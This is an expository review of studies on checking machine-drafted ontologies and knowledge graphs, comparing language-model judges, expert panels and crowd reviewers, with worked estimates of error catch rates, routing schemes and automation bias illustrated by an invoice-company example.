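Zhang, Daireaux and Alyaev (2026), in *Before Blaming the LLM, Diagnose the Workflow*, say that a machine-written statement must follow the grammar, use only terms from the ontology, and adequately represent what the user meant. Software can usually check the first two. In a real case from oil drilling, an agent had to describe a signal called "Bottom Hole Depth" and linked it to a depth and to the bottom of the hole. This would satisfy simple syntax checks. But the reference version also specifies that the depth is measured along the path of the well, which matters because wells curve. The request never mentioned this, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a language model acting as judge might not notice the omission either, unless somebody had given it the convention. They recommend software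 checks first, then a language model's review, then an expert for whatever remains uncertain.

### Can a language model replace the expert?

Language models had an early success as validators with the pizza mistake, which no scanner can detect. *LLM-driven Ontology Evaluation* (Tsaneva, Vasic and Sabou, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 30 pizza definitions, half of them correct and half with a "some" or an "only" missing or misused. The model was given each definition in three notations, and 92.22% of its 90 verdicts were right. In an earlier experiment on the same definitions, individual people scored 92.58%, but a majority vote among them was right every time.

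GPT-4 flagged all 45 faulty versions, though it named the wrong fault in four, and it wrongly flagged 3 of the 45 correct ones (about 7%). These results would be excellent for any reviewer, but the model needed worked examples to achieve them, and its accuracy fell to 86.67% when the definitions were in a machine-readable notation instead of English. The bigger limitation, which Tsaneva and colleagues acknowledge, is that pizza toppings are common knowledge, so the task tests logic without requiring specialist knowledge.

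GPT-4 did much worse on specialist knowledge in another test from that year. Boylan, Mangla and colleagues (2024), in *KGValidator*, had it judge 150 triples from each of several knowledge graphs. It was right about 95% of the time on triples about English words, but only 57–64% of the time on triples from a medical ontology, where guessing would get about half right. Searching the web hardly helped. The medical ontology counts "age group, performs, social behaviour" as true, for example. Nobody could confirm that from a website, because it depends on how the makers of the ontology use "age group" and "performs", just as the meaning of "framework agreement" depends on how the invoice company uses it.

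The models behind these results are now outdated. In a more recent comparison, the model was given the evidence and asked a narrower question. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) reports on 1,000 triples that an agent had extracted from climate papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three people each judged whether a quoted passage supported the triple. The model agreed with each person about as well as the people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.640–0.700, against 0.616–0.689), and it matched their majority verdict 97.7% of the time.

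Much of that last agreement would arise by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.798 against the majority. The two figures imply that roughly 6% of the triples lacked support. If the model rejected about as many triples as the people did, it caught around four in five of the unsupported ones. The calculation is rough, but a catch rate near 80% would be worthwhile at almost no cost. However, the model checked only whether a passage supports a statement, and a supported statement can still be false of the company.

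When a language model judges whether triples are true, its access to evidence can matter a lot. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), Llama-4-Scout searched the web with fixed queries and judged 19.9% of triples false. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their own queries and judged 1.7% and 1.4% false. Two of the paper's authors checked samples by hand and found 2% and 1% false. The stronger models' rates are close to the human ones, but this doesn't show that they rejected the same triples.

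### Sixteen disputed cases

The most striking results in favour of replacing people with models come from an Amazon paper, *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (Itoku, Theil and colleagues, 2025). People and models judged whether one concept is essential to another, for example whether mentoring requires verbal communication. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.97 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and the human annotators scored 0.68.

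The two scores come from very different conditions. Four annotators first labelled 973 pairs independently, using words such as "critical" and "beneficial" that each of them understood differently, and they agreed unanimously on only 22% of the pairs. In about 50 hours of meetings, they then settled that "required" means "always necessary" and agreed on a final label for each pair. The 0.68 score is based on comparing their first labels with these final ones, so it largely measures how far they were from a definition they had not yet agreed on. The model had the definition from the start, and in its best run it also had 200 examples with their final labels. But it still scored 0.76 with only a one-sentence instruction and no examples.

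The model's best run disagreed with the final human labels on 16 of the 324 pairs in the test. The original annotators reviewed those 16 pairs along with the model's reasoning, and sided with the model every time. Each review took about a minute, most of it spent reading. Itoku and colleagues conclude that the model had found oversights in the human labels.

The model may have been right about the disputed pairs, since people make mistakes when labeling 973 pairs. But the annotators read a detailed argument for the model's answer, and the paper mentions no matching argument for the original label. When Hayouni and colleagues tested GPT-4o's justifications, those for invalid links scored almost as well as those for valid ones, so agreement after a minute's reading is weak evidence that the model was right. Separate experiments have tested whether a machine's suggestions sway reviewers. The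 paper also doesn't report a recheck of the other 308 pairs, where the model and the final labels could share an error. A better test would have mixed the disputed pairs with undisputed ones, hidden which label came from the model, and supplied an argument for each side.

### A lenient judge

*From SQL Errors to Concept Gaps* (AlRabah, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with experts who had not seen its ratings. A language model had drafted knowledge graphs of two university database courses, with triples such as "inner join, part of, join". Five teachers (two instructors and three teaching assistants) rated a sample from their own course as valid, somewhat valid or invalid, and GPT-4o-mini rated the same items by the same rules. GPT-4o-mini rated 90.7% of the concepts fully valid, compared with 60.9% for the teachers.

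The real gap between the model and the teachers is probably a little smaller. Four of the five teachers came from the course with the worse graph, so that course dominates the human average, while the model's average counts both courses equally. The model's figure was 27 points above the teachers' in one course and 11.5 points above in the other. On triples, the totals nearly match, at 67.4% and 63.8%, but only because the model rated triples higher than the teachers did in one course and lower in the other.

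GPT-4o-mini never rated anything invalid, so it caught none of the outright errors that the teachers found. They rated 4.3% of concepts and 7.4% of triples invalid, and complained in particular about arrows that pointed the wrong way, making an advanced topic appear to be a prerequisite for a basic one. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and there were only five teachers, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current models. AlRabah and colleagues suggest using such a judge only for initial screening, but a judge that never rejects anything can't do much screening.

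Newer judges can also accept plausible additions that the source doesn't support. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) covers the reverse task, in which a model turns a small graph into a paragraph. Two other models then compared the paragraphs with the graphs. In 11 paragraphs that left out a fact, one judge found 10 of the omissions and the other found 9. In 12 cases where the model had added something the graph didn't support, the judges flagged only one. The samples are small, and one of the authors supplied the human verdicts. Still, the result makes sense, because a judge can look for each of the graph's facts in turn, whereas an unsupported addition usually seems reasonable. If experts had written a list of rules, it would help a judge find omissions from a draft ontology in the same way.

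Some developers have two models check each statement and keep only those that both accept. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes a graph built this way from a textbook. Both models accepted 6,157 of 8,000 triples. The paper calls the other 1,843 "faulty", although one model's rejection was enough to remove a triple. Requiring two approvals should catch more errors but also reject more correct triples. It can't catch mistakes that both models make, such as classifying a framework agreement as a contract, which any model trained on many contracts will probably do.

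### Sending only the doubtful items to people

Most proposals use routing rather than replacing people entirely. The model judges every item and gives a confidence level, the system accepts the confident verdicts, and people review the rest. Itoku and colleagues recommend this approach. *Full-Stack Knowledge Graph and LLM Framework for Post-Quantum Cyber Readiness* (Erlemann, Morris and Sathe, 2026) uses it in a graph of an organisation's servers, certificates and encryption keys, which shows what a future quantum computer could break into.

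Their model judges whether each link between two items is correct, such as whether a server uses a certificate, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The security team reviews a link if the confidence is below 0.5 (0.7 for links to cloud services and private networks), if the model contradicts a fixed rule, or if the item is especially important to the business. People had to review about 16 of nearly 4,000 links, or 0.4%.

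Erlemann and colleagues report a "validity rate" of 99.6% for the links. This appears to be the share that the system itself approved, since it is what remains after subtracting the 0.4%. It would measure accuracy only if somebody had checked the approved links independently.

With routing, nobody sees the errors a model makes confidently, and the framework agreement would probably be one of them. If 2% of 4,000 links were wrong, that would be 80 errors, and a team that saw 16 links could find at most 16 of them. The rule about important items helps because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The invoice company could similarly send a person every statement that affects whether money leaves the account.

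The Amazon results allow a small test of routing. The model rated each pair on a scale from "always necessary" to "not necessary", and only "always" counted as required, so "usually" was the borderline rating. If people had reviewed only the 72 pairs rated "usually", they would have seen 7 of the 16 disagreements and missed the other 9, which were among the 62 pairs rated "always". The annotators later sided with the model, but with this routing nobody would have known to discuss those 9 pairs. The ratings aren't confidence scores, but they did carry some information, since the 190 pairs with lower ratings contained no disagreements.

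An expert could estimate the number of confident errors by checking a random sample of the accepted items. If the expert checks 300 and finds no errors, the error rate among all accepted items is very probably below 1%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number checked. At a minute each, this takes five hours, which is little time to spend on a structure that determines which invoices get paid. The 1% limit holds only if the expert notices every error in the sample.

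## How experts review a draft and how many errors they find

How many errors experts miss depends on their knowledge, but also on what the developers show them, which answers they may give, how many people judge each item and what happens when they disagree.

### What the reviewer sees

Reviewing a draft brings back the old knowledge bottleneck. *On the Role of Domain Experts in LLM-based Knowledge Formalization* (Vandevelde, 2025) points out that domain experts cannot interpret the logic, while knowledge engineers do not know the field well enough to judge it.

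In practice, knowledge engineers seem to do much of the checking. Li, Dragisic and colleagues (2019), in *User validation in ontology alignment*, surveyed 24 users of alignment software, which matches the concepts of one ontology with those of another. 46% were knowledge engineers only, 25% were both engineers and domain experts, 8% were domain experts only, and the rest were neither. The survey is small, but people with these backgrounds would be unlikely to know how one company uses its framework agreements.

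Developers can show the purchasing manager the same line of the draft in several forms:

- a formula: FrameworkAgreement ⊑ Contract
- a sentence: "Every framework agreement is a contract."
- a diagram: two labelled boxes joined by an arrow
- a source: the sentence beside a passage from the company's files
- a consequence: "Invoice 2101 cites framework agreement 12. The agent will pay it."

Most domain experts cannot use the formula. Software can turn it into a sentence, but *Redundancy-free Verbalization of Individuals for Ontology Validation* (2016) argues that sentences which follow the formal statements word for word are poorly suited to validation. These sentences copy the logic's structure, including its repetitions, but the expert needs the meaning.

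Vandevelde favours letting experts try out the draft. One tool, the Interactive Consultant, turns a set of logical rules into a form with a field for each variable. In an example about driving, the rules require either a full permit, with a minimum age of 18, or a learner's permit, with a minimum age of 16. A user who enters an age of 15 sees that driving is not allowed and can ask why, and the tool then shows the rules and the input responsible.

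This could matter a great deal for the framework agreement. The purchasing manager might well approve the sentence but would probably object to paying an invoice for work that nobody ordered. However, trying out cases exposes only errors that affect those cases, and somebody has to think of the cases. Vandevelde considers the tool useful for knowledge bases of up to 1,600 lines, which is a judgement from experience, not a measurement of how many errors reviewers catch.

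### Verdicts and disagreements

In the simplest form of review, experts mark each item right or wrong. The annotators who judged the ReproduceMeON links also recorded how certain they were, and the database teachers could choose "somewhat valid". More detailed answers help whoever repairs the draft, but they take longer and give reviewers more to disagree about.

Reviewers also get bored. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) describes software that proposes new axioms for an ontology. Its developers turned the axioms into sentences for online workers to verify, and added test questions to check that the workers were paying attention. An employer could test its own experts this way, but would need to explain the test questions tactfully.

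When several people judge an item, the review needs a rule for handling disagreement. Li and colleagues describe two options, a vote or a stricter rule that accepts an item only if everyone agrees.

Discussion is slower but can reveal that reviewers were answering different questions, as it did for the four Amazon annotators. Itoku and colleagues report that reaching a consensus took about four minutes per pair. The 50 hours of meetings took up about 200 hours of working time if all four attended throughout.

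Li and colleagues distinguish errors caused by a lack of expertise from deliberate disagreements, which arise because reviewers view the field differently. For example, the legal department may say that a framework agreement is a contract while the purchasing department says it is not. A vote would only reflect which department had more reviewers. The ontology probably needs two concepts, one for legally binding documents and one for documents that authorise payment.

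### Planted errors in pizza definitions

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing how many errors a draft contains, and the easiest way to know is to plant them. Tsaneva (2021) did this in *Human Centric ontology evaluation*, in the experiment behind the 92.58% human score on pizza definitions. Tsaneva altered 15 definitions. Five were missing a necessary "some", five used "only" instead of "some", and five were missing the "only" that rules out extra toppings.

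The reviewers were 88 master's students in computing subjects at a university in Vienna. Each screen showed a pizza's menu entry on the left and its formal definition on the right. Students could mark the definition as correct, choose one of several repairs or write a comment. One of the repairs was never correct and was included partly to expose students who clicked at random. Each student saw ten definitions as diagrams and ten in each of two styles of English. Students took 57 seconds on average to judge a definition.

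| Definition shown | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Missing "some" | 87% |
| "Only" in place of "some" | 89% |
| Missing "only" | 95% |
| Correct definition | 95% |

On average across the three defects, the students caught about 90% of the planted errors and had a false-alarm rate of about 5%. These are good results for people who were mostly beginners or intermediates in ontology modelling.

#### Display

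Students gave slightly more right answers overall with the diagrams (93.75%) than with the two English versions (92.24% and 91.75%). They were also slightly faster with the diagrams, and 74% preferred them. *A Human Computation Approach for Ontology Restrictions Verification* (2021), a conference paper on this task, also recommends a visual display.

Two percentage points is a small difference, however, and results for individual definitions varied much more. For one definition, students gave 60% right answers in one English style and 93% in the other. For another, they gave about 90% right answers in both English styles but only 66% with the diagram, which took them almost two and a half minutes on average. The best display also differed for each kind of defect. A developer who doesn't know which errors a draft contains might do better showing a diagram and a sentence together, though the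 experiment did not test this.

The students' comments support the complaint about word-for-word sentences. Some found "amongst other things" unclear, and others stumbled over "and/or". Examples in the instructions also helped. The instructions illustrated statements that combined "some" and "only", and 94% of answers to these were right. They gave no examples of statements with just one of the two words, and 83% of answers to those were right.

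#### Prior knowledge

Before the experiment, the students rated their own knowledge and took a short test on the meaning of "some" and "only". The test scores predicted how accurate they would be, but the self-ratings did not, and students who claimed more knowledge of ontology languages did worse. The test best predicted who would notice a missing or misused "some", and was least useful for the missing "only", which most students noticed anyway.

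An organisation choosing reviewers should test candidates on a few items with known answers, rather than only asking whether they feel qualified.

Practice may also make reviewers more accurate. Tsaneva found no significant improvement in accuracy over time, only in speed. But averaging the results for each definition gives about 85% correct answers for the first ten definitions, 94% for the next ten and 99% for the last ten. All the students worked through these three sets in the same order, so either the last set was easier or the students had learned what to look for. If they had learned, it may be worth rechecking the first hour of an expert's review.

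#### Why real drafts are harder

The students could check the definitions against a menu, but the purchasing manager has to compare the draft with what he or she remembers about the company. The students also had good reason to be suspicious because half of the definitions were wrong, whereas a reviewer who has just approved fifty correct lines expects the next one to be correct too. The students also earned course credit for accuracy.

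The students' majority verdicts were all correct, with nearly 30 votes for each definition in each format. A company can rarely ask 30 people, but even three would help if they make independent mistakes. If each catches 90% of errors, a majority of the three catches 97%. But if each catches only 40%, a majority catches 35%, which is worse than one person alone. A majority vote will also miss any error that only one reviewer notices.

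### Experts and crowds on biological hierarchies

Mortensen, Telis and colleagues (2016), in *Is the crowd better as an assistant or a replacement*, ran a review without a menu. They selected 200 statements from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary that biologists use to describe what genes do. Each stated that one concept is a kind of another. Software had inferred these statements from other axioms and no curator had written them, so they were more likely than most to contain unnoticed errors.

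Five experts, all co-authors of the paper, first reviewed the 200 statements alone. For each statement, they saw the two concepts, their definitions and a plain sentence, and marked the statement as correct or incorrect. They agreed unanimously on 124 statements. For the rest, each expert read the others' anonymous answers and comments and answered again, a procedure called the Delphi method. A verdict required agreement from at least four of the five experts, and 19 statements never reached that threshold.

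The five experts found 16 errors, 14 of which came from two vaguely named concepts, one about acids and one about metals. For example, the ontology classified a response to nitrate as a response to acid, and a response to silver ions as a response to metal nanoparticles. The ontology's editors had meanwhile corrected the acid errors independently, which suggests that the experts were right. But the errors weren't planted, so nobody knows how many the experts missed or what share they caught.

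Mortensen and colleagues then had online workers judge the same statements, with 25 answers for each, under eight combinations of platform, pay and worker quality. They used the AUC, where chance gives 0.5, to measure how well the crowd told correct statements from incorrect ones. The results ranged from 0.44 to 0.73, and three combinations fell below chance. Selecting workers more strictly did not reliably improve the results.

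This result was disappointing because the same method had worked on SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary for medical records. There the crowd identified 39 errors in 200 statements, with an AUC of 0.83. It agreed with individual experts about as well as they agreed with each other, and it cost $0.50 a statement instead of $2.00. The errors included classifying diabetes as a disorder of the abdomen, which an attentive layperson could question.

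Mortensen and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference. The Gene Ontology uses more obscure terms, and workers who looked them up would have found less. It also contained fewer errors, which may have made the workers hesitate to report one. They suggest counting search results to decide who should check a statement, and sending it to the crowd if there are many results or to an expert if there are few.

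That rule would fail at the invoice company. A search for "framework agreement" returns plenty of pages, and many would confirm that it is a contract. A better rule would send the crowd only statements that do not depend on how the company does things, such as "cleaning is a service".

### DRAGON-AI

The pizza students and the Gene Ontology panel were not checking text by a language model. For that, the most informative test is by Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)*. Their system completes entries in biomedical and related ontologies much as a code editor completes a line of code:

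1. An editor enters part of a new term, perhaps only its name, such as "hydroxyprolinuria".
2. The software searches for similar existing entries, ten by default. It finds "cystathioninuria", for instance, which means too much of the substance cystathionine in the urine. It also favours variety, so that the results include related chemicals as well as related conditions.
3. A language model receives these entries as examples. Readable names replace the numerical codes, which models tend to invent.
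4. The model returns the missing parts, which may include a definition and relations to other terms.
5. The software removes any relation to a term that does not exist.

#### Relations

Toro and colleagues tested the system on ten ontologies, covering subjects from cells and diseases to food and the environment. They held back 50 recent terms from each (40 from one), hid parts of these entries and asked the system to restore the hidden parts. Most of the terms were newer than the training data of the two GPT models, so these models could not have memorised them.

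GPT-4 did best on relations. When it proposed that one term was a kind of another, its parent, it was right about nine times in ten (precision 0.894), but it found only half of the parents in the ontology (recall 0.5). Across all relation types, precision was 0.802 and recall was 0.505. A reasoner working from the existing axioms recovered about a third of the parents, with perfect precision by definition.

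These scores are based on the published ontology as ground truth, with partial credit for a parent that is correct but too general. Toro and colleagues reviewed the apparent errors and found that many were valid alternatives or relations missing from the ontology, so the true precision is probably higher.

#### Definitions

An exact match is no use for judging definitions, since two good ones can use different words. Toro and colleagues therefore recruited 24 ontology editors and curators to rate them. The reviewers worked independently, with at least two for each ontology, and did not know which definitions came from people and which from a model. They gave scores from 1 to 5, where 3 meant acceptable:

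| Who wrote the definition | Biological accuracy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Human curators | 4.33 | 4.07 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.06 | 3.63 |
| GPT-4 | 3.97 | 3.57 |
| Nous-Hermes 13B, an open model | 3.78 | 3.39 |

The models' definitions were acceptable on average but significantly worse than the curators'. The difference was larger for the overall score than for accuracy, so part of it was probably due to usefulness or style rather than accuracy.

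Reviewers could also state how confident they were in each rating. The human definitions had a clear lead among the most confident ratings, but the lead shrank as confidence fell and disappeared at the lowest level. The correlation between confidence and the size of the lead was 0.973. Some reviewers said they felt the AI was "gaslighting" them.

This suggests that a company should not assign the review to whoever has time. A colleague from another department may think a definition is as good as one written by a person, even though an insider would reject it, and the colleague's approval would count as much in the record as an insider's.

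In a further test on three ontologies, the model also received public discussions in which users request new terms and editors debate them. GPT-4's accuracy score rose from 4.04 to 4.24, while the human definitions scored 4.44. The invoice company's equivalent would be e-mails in which the purchasing department explains why it refused to pay something.

#### Limits

An average rating of 3.57 doesn't show how many definitions contained a false statement or how many of those statements the reviewers noticed. To measure the catch rate, someone would have to insert one false clause into a set of good definitions and count how many reviewers object to it.

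Reviewers could choose whether to rate their own confidence. Toro and colleagues conclude that novices are easier to fool, but they measured confidence, not experience, and Tsaneva found no relationship between students' self-ratings and their accuracy. Unsure reviewers may have given everything a middling score, which would close the gap without anyone being fooled. They would still be poor reviewers, but for a different reason.

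The models date from 2023. Current ones surely write better definitions, and the gap may have narrowed for confident reviewers as well. If so, there are fewer errors to find, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

### How many errors remain after review

A catch rate becomes useful when it is combined with two other numbers. Let e be the share of wrong items in the draft, d the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. If the reviewers accept every item they don't flag, the share of errors among the accepted items is

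e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The fraction is the share of all items that are wrong and get through review, divided by the share of all items that get through, whether wrong or correct.

Take a draft of 1,000 items, of which 200 are wrong. This is roughly the error share among the ReproduceMeON links. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, reviewers discard 40 of the 800 correct items and keep 760:

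| Catch rate | Wrong items accepted | All items accepted | Error share after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 780 | 2.6% |
| 70% | 60 | 820 | 7.3% |
| 40% | 120 | 880 | 13.6% |
| 0% | 200 | 960 | 20.8% |

The pizza students' rates correspond to the top row. It is unknown which row describes a purchasing manager reviewing a machine-made ontology. At 40%, the review removes fewer than half of the errors, but the company would now call the draft validated. A reviewer who catches no errors makes the draft slightly worse by removing correct items.

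A second reviewer helps if the two make independent mistakes. Suppose each catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct items, and an item needs approval from both. Together they catch 91% of the errors, and the error share after review falls from 7.3% with one reviewer to 2.4%. However, they also discard 78 correct items instead of 40. Independence is doubtful, though, because two people from the accounts department would probably both accept the framework agreement.

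False alarms matter more as drafts improve. If only 50 of the 1,000 items are wrong, a reviewer with the same rates flags 35 wrong items and about 48 correct ones. Most of the flags are then mistaken, so whoever repairs the draft needs to check them before changing anything.

#### When reviewers are often wrong

Ontology alignment researchers have dealt with fallible reviewers for years. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which user validation still helped when up to 20% of users' answers were wrong, though they add that the exact threshold depends on the software. The field's regular evaluation campaign uses a program to simulate the user, and since 2015 it has also simulated users who make mistakes.

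No single threshold can hold for every draft, because the same reviewer can improve a bad draft and make a good one worse. Suppose a reviewer misjudges 20% of the correct items and 20% of the wrong ones. In a draft with 20% errors, the review cuts the error share to 5.9% but also discards a fifth of the correct items. F1, which weighs precision and recall equally, falls from 0.89 to 0.86 (counting recall only against the correct items in the draft). In a draft where half the items are wrong, the same reviewer raises F1 from 0.67 to 0.80. For an agent that pays invoices, a false permission is worse than a missing one, so the company may accept a lower F1 in exchange for fewer errors.

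A wrong verdict can also cause further errors if software draws conclusions from it. Li and colleagues describe a system that treats every match a user has approved as fixed. If another match conflicts with an approved one, the system has to remove the other match, even if it is correct. At the invoice company, suppose the draft also contained the correct rule that no framework agreement authorises a payment. If the manager had already approved "framework agreement" as a kind of payment-authorising contract, such a system would delete the rule that could have exposed the mistake. Li and colleagues mention protections such as warning users about contradictory verdicts and asking them to reassess earlier ones.

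#### A review without a catch rate

Projects often report that experts reviewed a structure, but not how well they did so. *MAGR-TCM* (Lv, Pan and colleagues, November 2026) describes a knowledge graph for a system that uses traditional Chinese medicine to advise women on gynaecological complaints. GPT-4 extracted the concepts and relations from 741 case records, and Gemini checked them for consistency. A panel of experts then reviewed every record, corrected the errors they found and reviewed the result again. The finished graph has 10,231 entities and 32,051 relations.

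The experts read all 741 records, a more thorough review than most projects manage. Lv and colleagues conclude that it "effectively eliminated" potential systematic errors and the risk of hallucinations. But in describing the review, they don't report how many corrections the experts made, how often the experts agreed with each other, or what share of the errors they caught. The corrections show that the experts found some errors, but without knowing that share, readers can't tell how many they missed.

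The missing figure, the share of errors that experts catch, would have been easy to obtain. Before the review, a colleague could have altered 50 relations in the draft, kept a list, and counted afterwards how many the experts had corrected. The planted errors would need to resemble real ones, because experts will catch nearly all errors that are obviously wrong.

Another method uses two reviewers who work separately, and it doesn't require planting errors. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 20 of the second one's 30, which suggests a catch rate of about two thirds. If the first reviewer's 40 errors are two thirds of the total, the draft contained about 60, of which the two reviewers together found 50. This estimate of the total is too low if some errors are hard for everybody to find, because those appear on neither list.

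### Omissions and working hours

The formula doesn't account for true statements missing from the draft. A reviewer who can only accept or reject items can raise precision but not recall, and each false alarm, a correct item rejected by mistake, lowers recall slightly. Suppose a field has 1,000 true statements of the form "X is a kind of Y", and a system with DRAGON-AI's scores drafts them. It would propose about 559 statements, of which 500 are right. A perfect reviewer would remove all 59 errors, but the approved structure would still lack half of the true statements. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would lack slightly more than half.

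Toro and colleagues could measure recall because human editors had already written the entries that the system had to restore. An organisation drafting its first ontology has no such entries, so it can't measure recall this way. It also can't rely on paid online workers to identify missing information, because that requires knowledge of the field. Tsaneva's literature review found no study that had asked them to do so.

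Experts therefore need a separate task for finding omissions, preferably before they see the draft, because a long, tidy list makes it hard to think of what is missing. The purchasing manager could write down the twenty rules that would cost the company most if neglected, and a colleague could count how many are in the draft. If six are missing, the draft's recall for important rules is around 70%. This estimate is rough, but the exercise also gives the company the six missing rules. The review form should also have a place for additions. Li and colleagues say a good alignment interface should let users create new matches.

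The pipeline that linked the 33 ReproduceMeON ontologies produced 95,000 candidate pairs. One person spending a minute on each pair would need about 1,580 hours, or most of a working year. If three people judged every pair, they would need 4,750 hours in total, not counting meetings about disputed cases. At the prices Mortensen and colleagues paid for medical statements, one expert verdict on every pair would cost $190,000.

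Even a crowd is too slow to check the largest graphs. *Evaluating Knowledge Graphs with Hybrid Intelligence* (Tsaneva, 2023) cites a calculation that one crowdsourcing method would take 3,000 years to check DBpedia, a large graph that software extracts automatically. Tsaneva has helped develop software that cuts the manual work of preparing a review by up to 88%, but people still have to give the verdicts.

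With a fixed budget, an organisation has to choose between checking many items once and checking fewer items several times. In 1,000 hours, at a minute per verdict, reviewers can judge 60,000 items once or 20,000 items three times. If 20% of the items are wrong and each reviewer catches 70% of the errors, as assumed earlier, single reviews find 8,400 errors. Triple reviews find at most about 3,900, even if one objection is enough to reject an item. Checking more items once is therefore better unless some errors do much more harm than others. In the invoice company's ontology, an error in the rules that release money does much more harm than one in the types of cleaning contract, so three reviewers should check those rules and one is enough for the contract types.

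Reviewers can also save time by looking for causes that several errors share. In the Gene Ontology, two vague names produced 14 of the 16 errors, and an expert who had asked what "acid" meant there could have dealt with nine statements at once. Similarly, the framework agreement error is one wrong line high in the hierarchy, but every framework agreement in the company's files inherits it.

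## How a machine's suggestion changes the reviewer's verdict

A purchasing manager who reviews a machine-made ontology starts from a draft answer, such as "Every framework agreement is a contract", and only has to decide whether to object. Many review tools add a second suggestion, a model's verdict on that statement, often with reasons. The company can switch off these verdicts, but it can't remove the draft answer, because that is what the manager has to review.

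Both kinds of suggestion can lead to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security auditors, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by approving the line about framework agreements, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

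A related effect is anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the first piece of information they receive. When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a suggestion moves them:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone first estimates 40, then sees a suggestion of 60 and settles on 50, their weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the suggestion, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

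In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The system's estimate influenced the final answers almost as much as the experts' own first estimates did. This can be reasonable, since a good second opinion ought to count, and the experts' results improved overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

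Anchoring is more likely to change which question an ontology reviewer considers than to pull the answer partway toward the draft, because the reviewer must choose between "contract" and "not a contract". A manager reviewing a draft that classifies a framework agreement as a contract considers whether it could pass as one, which it could. The manager might otherwise have started from how the purchasing department sorts its documents.

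### Nineteen engineers and a model's verdict

*Large Language Models Assisting Ontology Evaluation* (Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test in ontology work. Its system, OE-Assist, shows a reviewer a model's verdict on whether an ontology can answer a competency question. One question in the collection is how an organ (the instrument) was arranged at a particular time. An ontology can answer this only if it represents organs, their parts and periods of time, and connects them properly.

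Nineteen knowledge engineers from eight institutions each received 20 such tasks, all with complex questions. The ontologies could answer half of the questions. For ten tasks, the engineers also saw a yes-or-no verdict from OpenAI's o1-preview and a database query that was supposed to support it. For the other ten they had only the question, a one-line background story and the ontology, which they could browse in a standard editor. The researchers varied the order and balanced the tasks, so each question came up about equally often with and without help. They could therefore compare accuracy on the same questions:

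| Questions | Accuracy without the model's verdict | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's verdict right | 70.5% | 83.2% |
| Model's verdict wrong | 71.9% | 43.9% |
| All questions, as reported | 72% | 76% |

Correct verdicts from the model raised the engineers' accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by 28. When shown a wrong verdict, the engineers did worse than chance on questions they could mostly answer without help. The overall gain of four points was not statistically significant. It is also larger than the two effects imply. The model was right on 70% of the questions, so the weighted average would be a gain of about half a point. Lippolis and colleagues probably calculated the overall figures differently.

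The experiment was small. The model was wrong on only six questions, which leaves about 57 answers given with the model's wrong verdict and 57 given without it. Both effects only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some participants had also worked on the ontologies years earlier.

The study can't show whether expertise protects reviewers from wrong verdicts. It counted professors as experts and had only five of them. It also reports accuracy by expertise only as a change during the session. Experts improved by 29 points without help and by 6 with it, while the others improved by 6 points without help and little with it. People may learn less when a model supplies the answer, but the evidence is weak.

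The engineers felt that the machine's suggestions helped. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the tasks' difficulty at 2.75 without the suggestions and 2.52 with them. The professors' ratings fell from 2.67 to 2.44 and the others' from 2.84 to 2.69. In a questionnaire, 63% strongly agreed that the suggestions were useful. The study limited each group of ten tasks to 20 minutes but reports no completion times, so it is unknown whether the suggestions saved time.

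The engineers also thought aloud as they worked. Many began with the model's query and searched the ontology for the names in it, while others explored the ontology before reading the query. Starting from the query seems likely to cause anchoring, so comparing the two groups' accuracy would have been useful.

The models alone did about as well as the engineers. On the 20 questions, o1-preview averaged 75% over several runs, o3-mini 72% and GPT-4o 55%, where guessing would get 50%. Lippolis and colleagues also tested them on a larger set of 1,393 questions, of which the ontologies could answer 1,204. A model could be right most of the time by always answering "yes", so the researchers used macro-F1, which gives the "yes" and "no" answers equal weight. o1-preview scored 0.66, o3-mini 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.48, compared with 0.43 for random guessing. Current models would surely do better, so it matters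 how their accuracy affects the people who see their verdicts.

### How accurate the model has to be

Let p be the share of the model's verdicts that are right. Showing them helps on average if the gain from the right ones exceeds the loss from the wrong ones:

p × 12.7 > (1 − p) × 28.1

This holds when p is above 28.1 / 40.8, or about 69%. At 70%, o1-preview was almost exactly at the break-even point.

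A more accurate model would help the engineers more, but they would add less to its verdicts. By the same figures, an engineer who sees the model's verdicts is right 83.2% of the time when the model is right and 43.9% of the time when it is wrong. If the model were 90% accurate, the engineer would be about 79% accurate, so the company would get better answers by using the model alone. The model alone overtakes the assisted engineer at an accuracy of about 72%. The assisted engineer therefore beats both the unaided engineer and the model alone only when the model's accuracy is between 69% and 72%.

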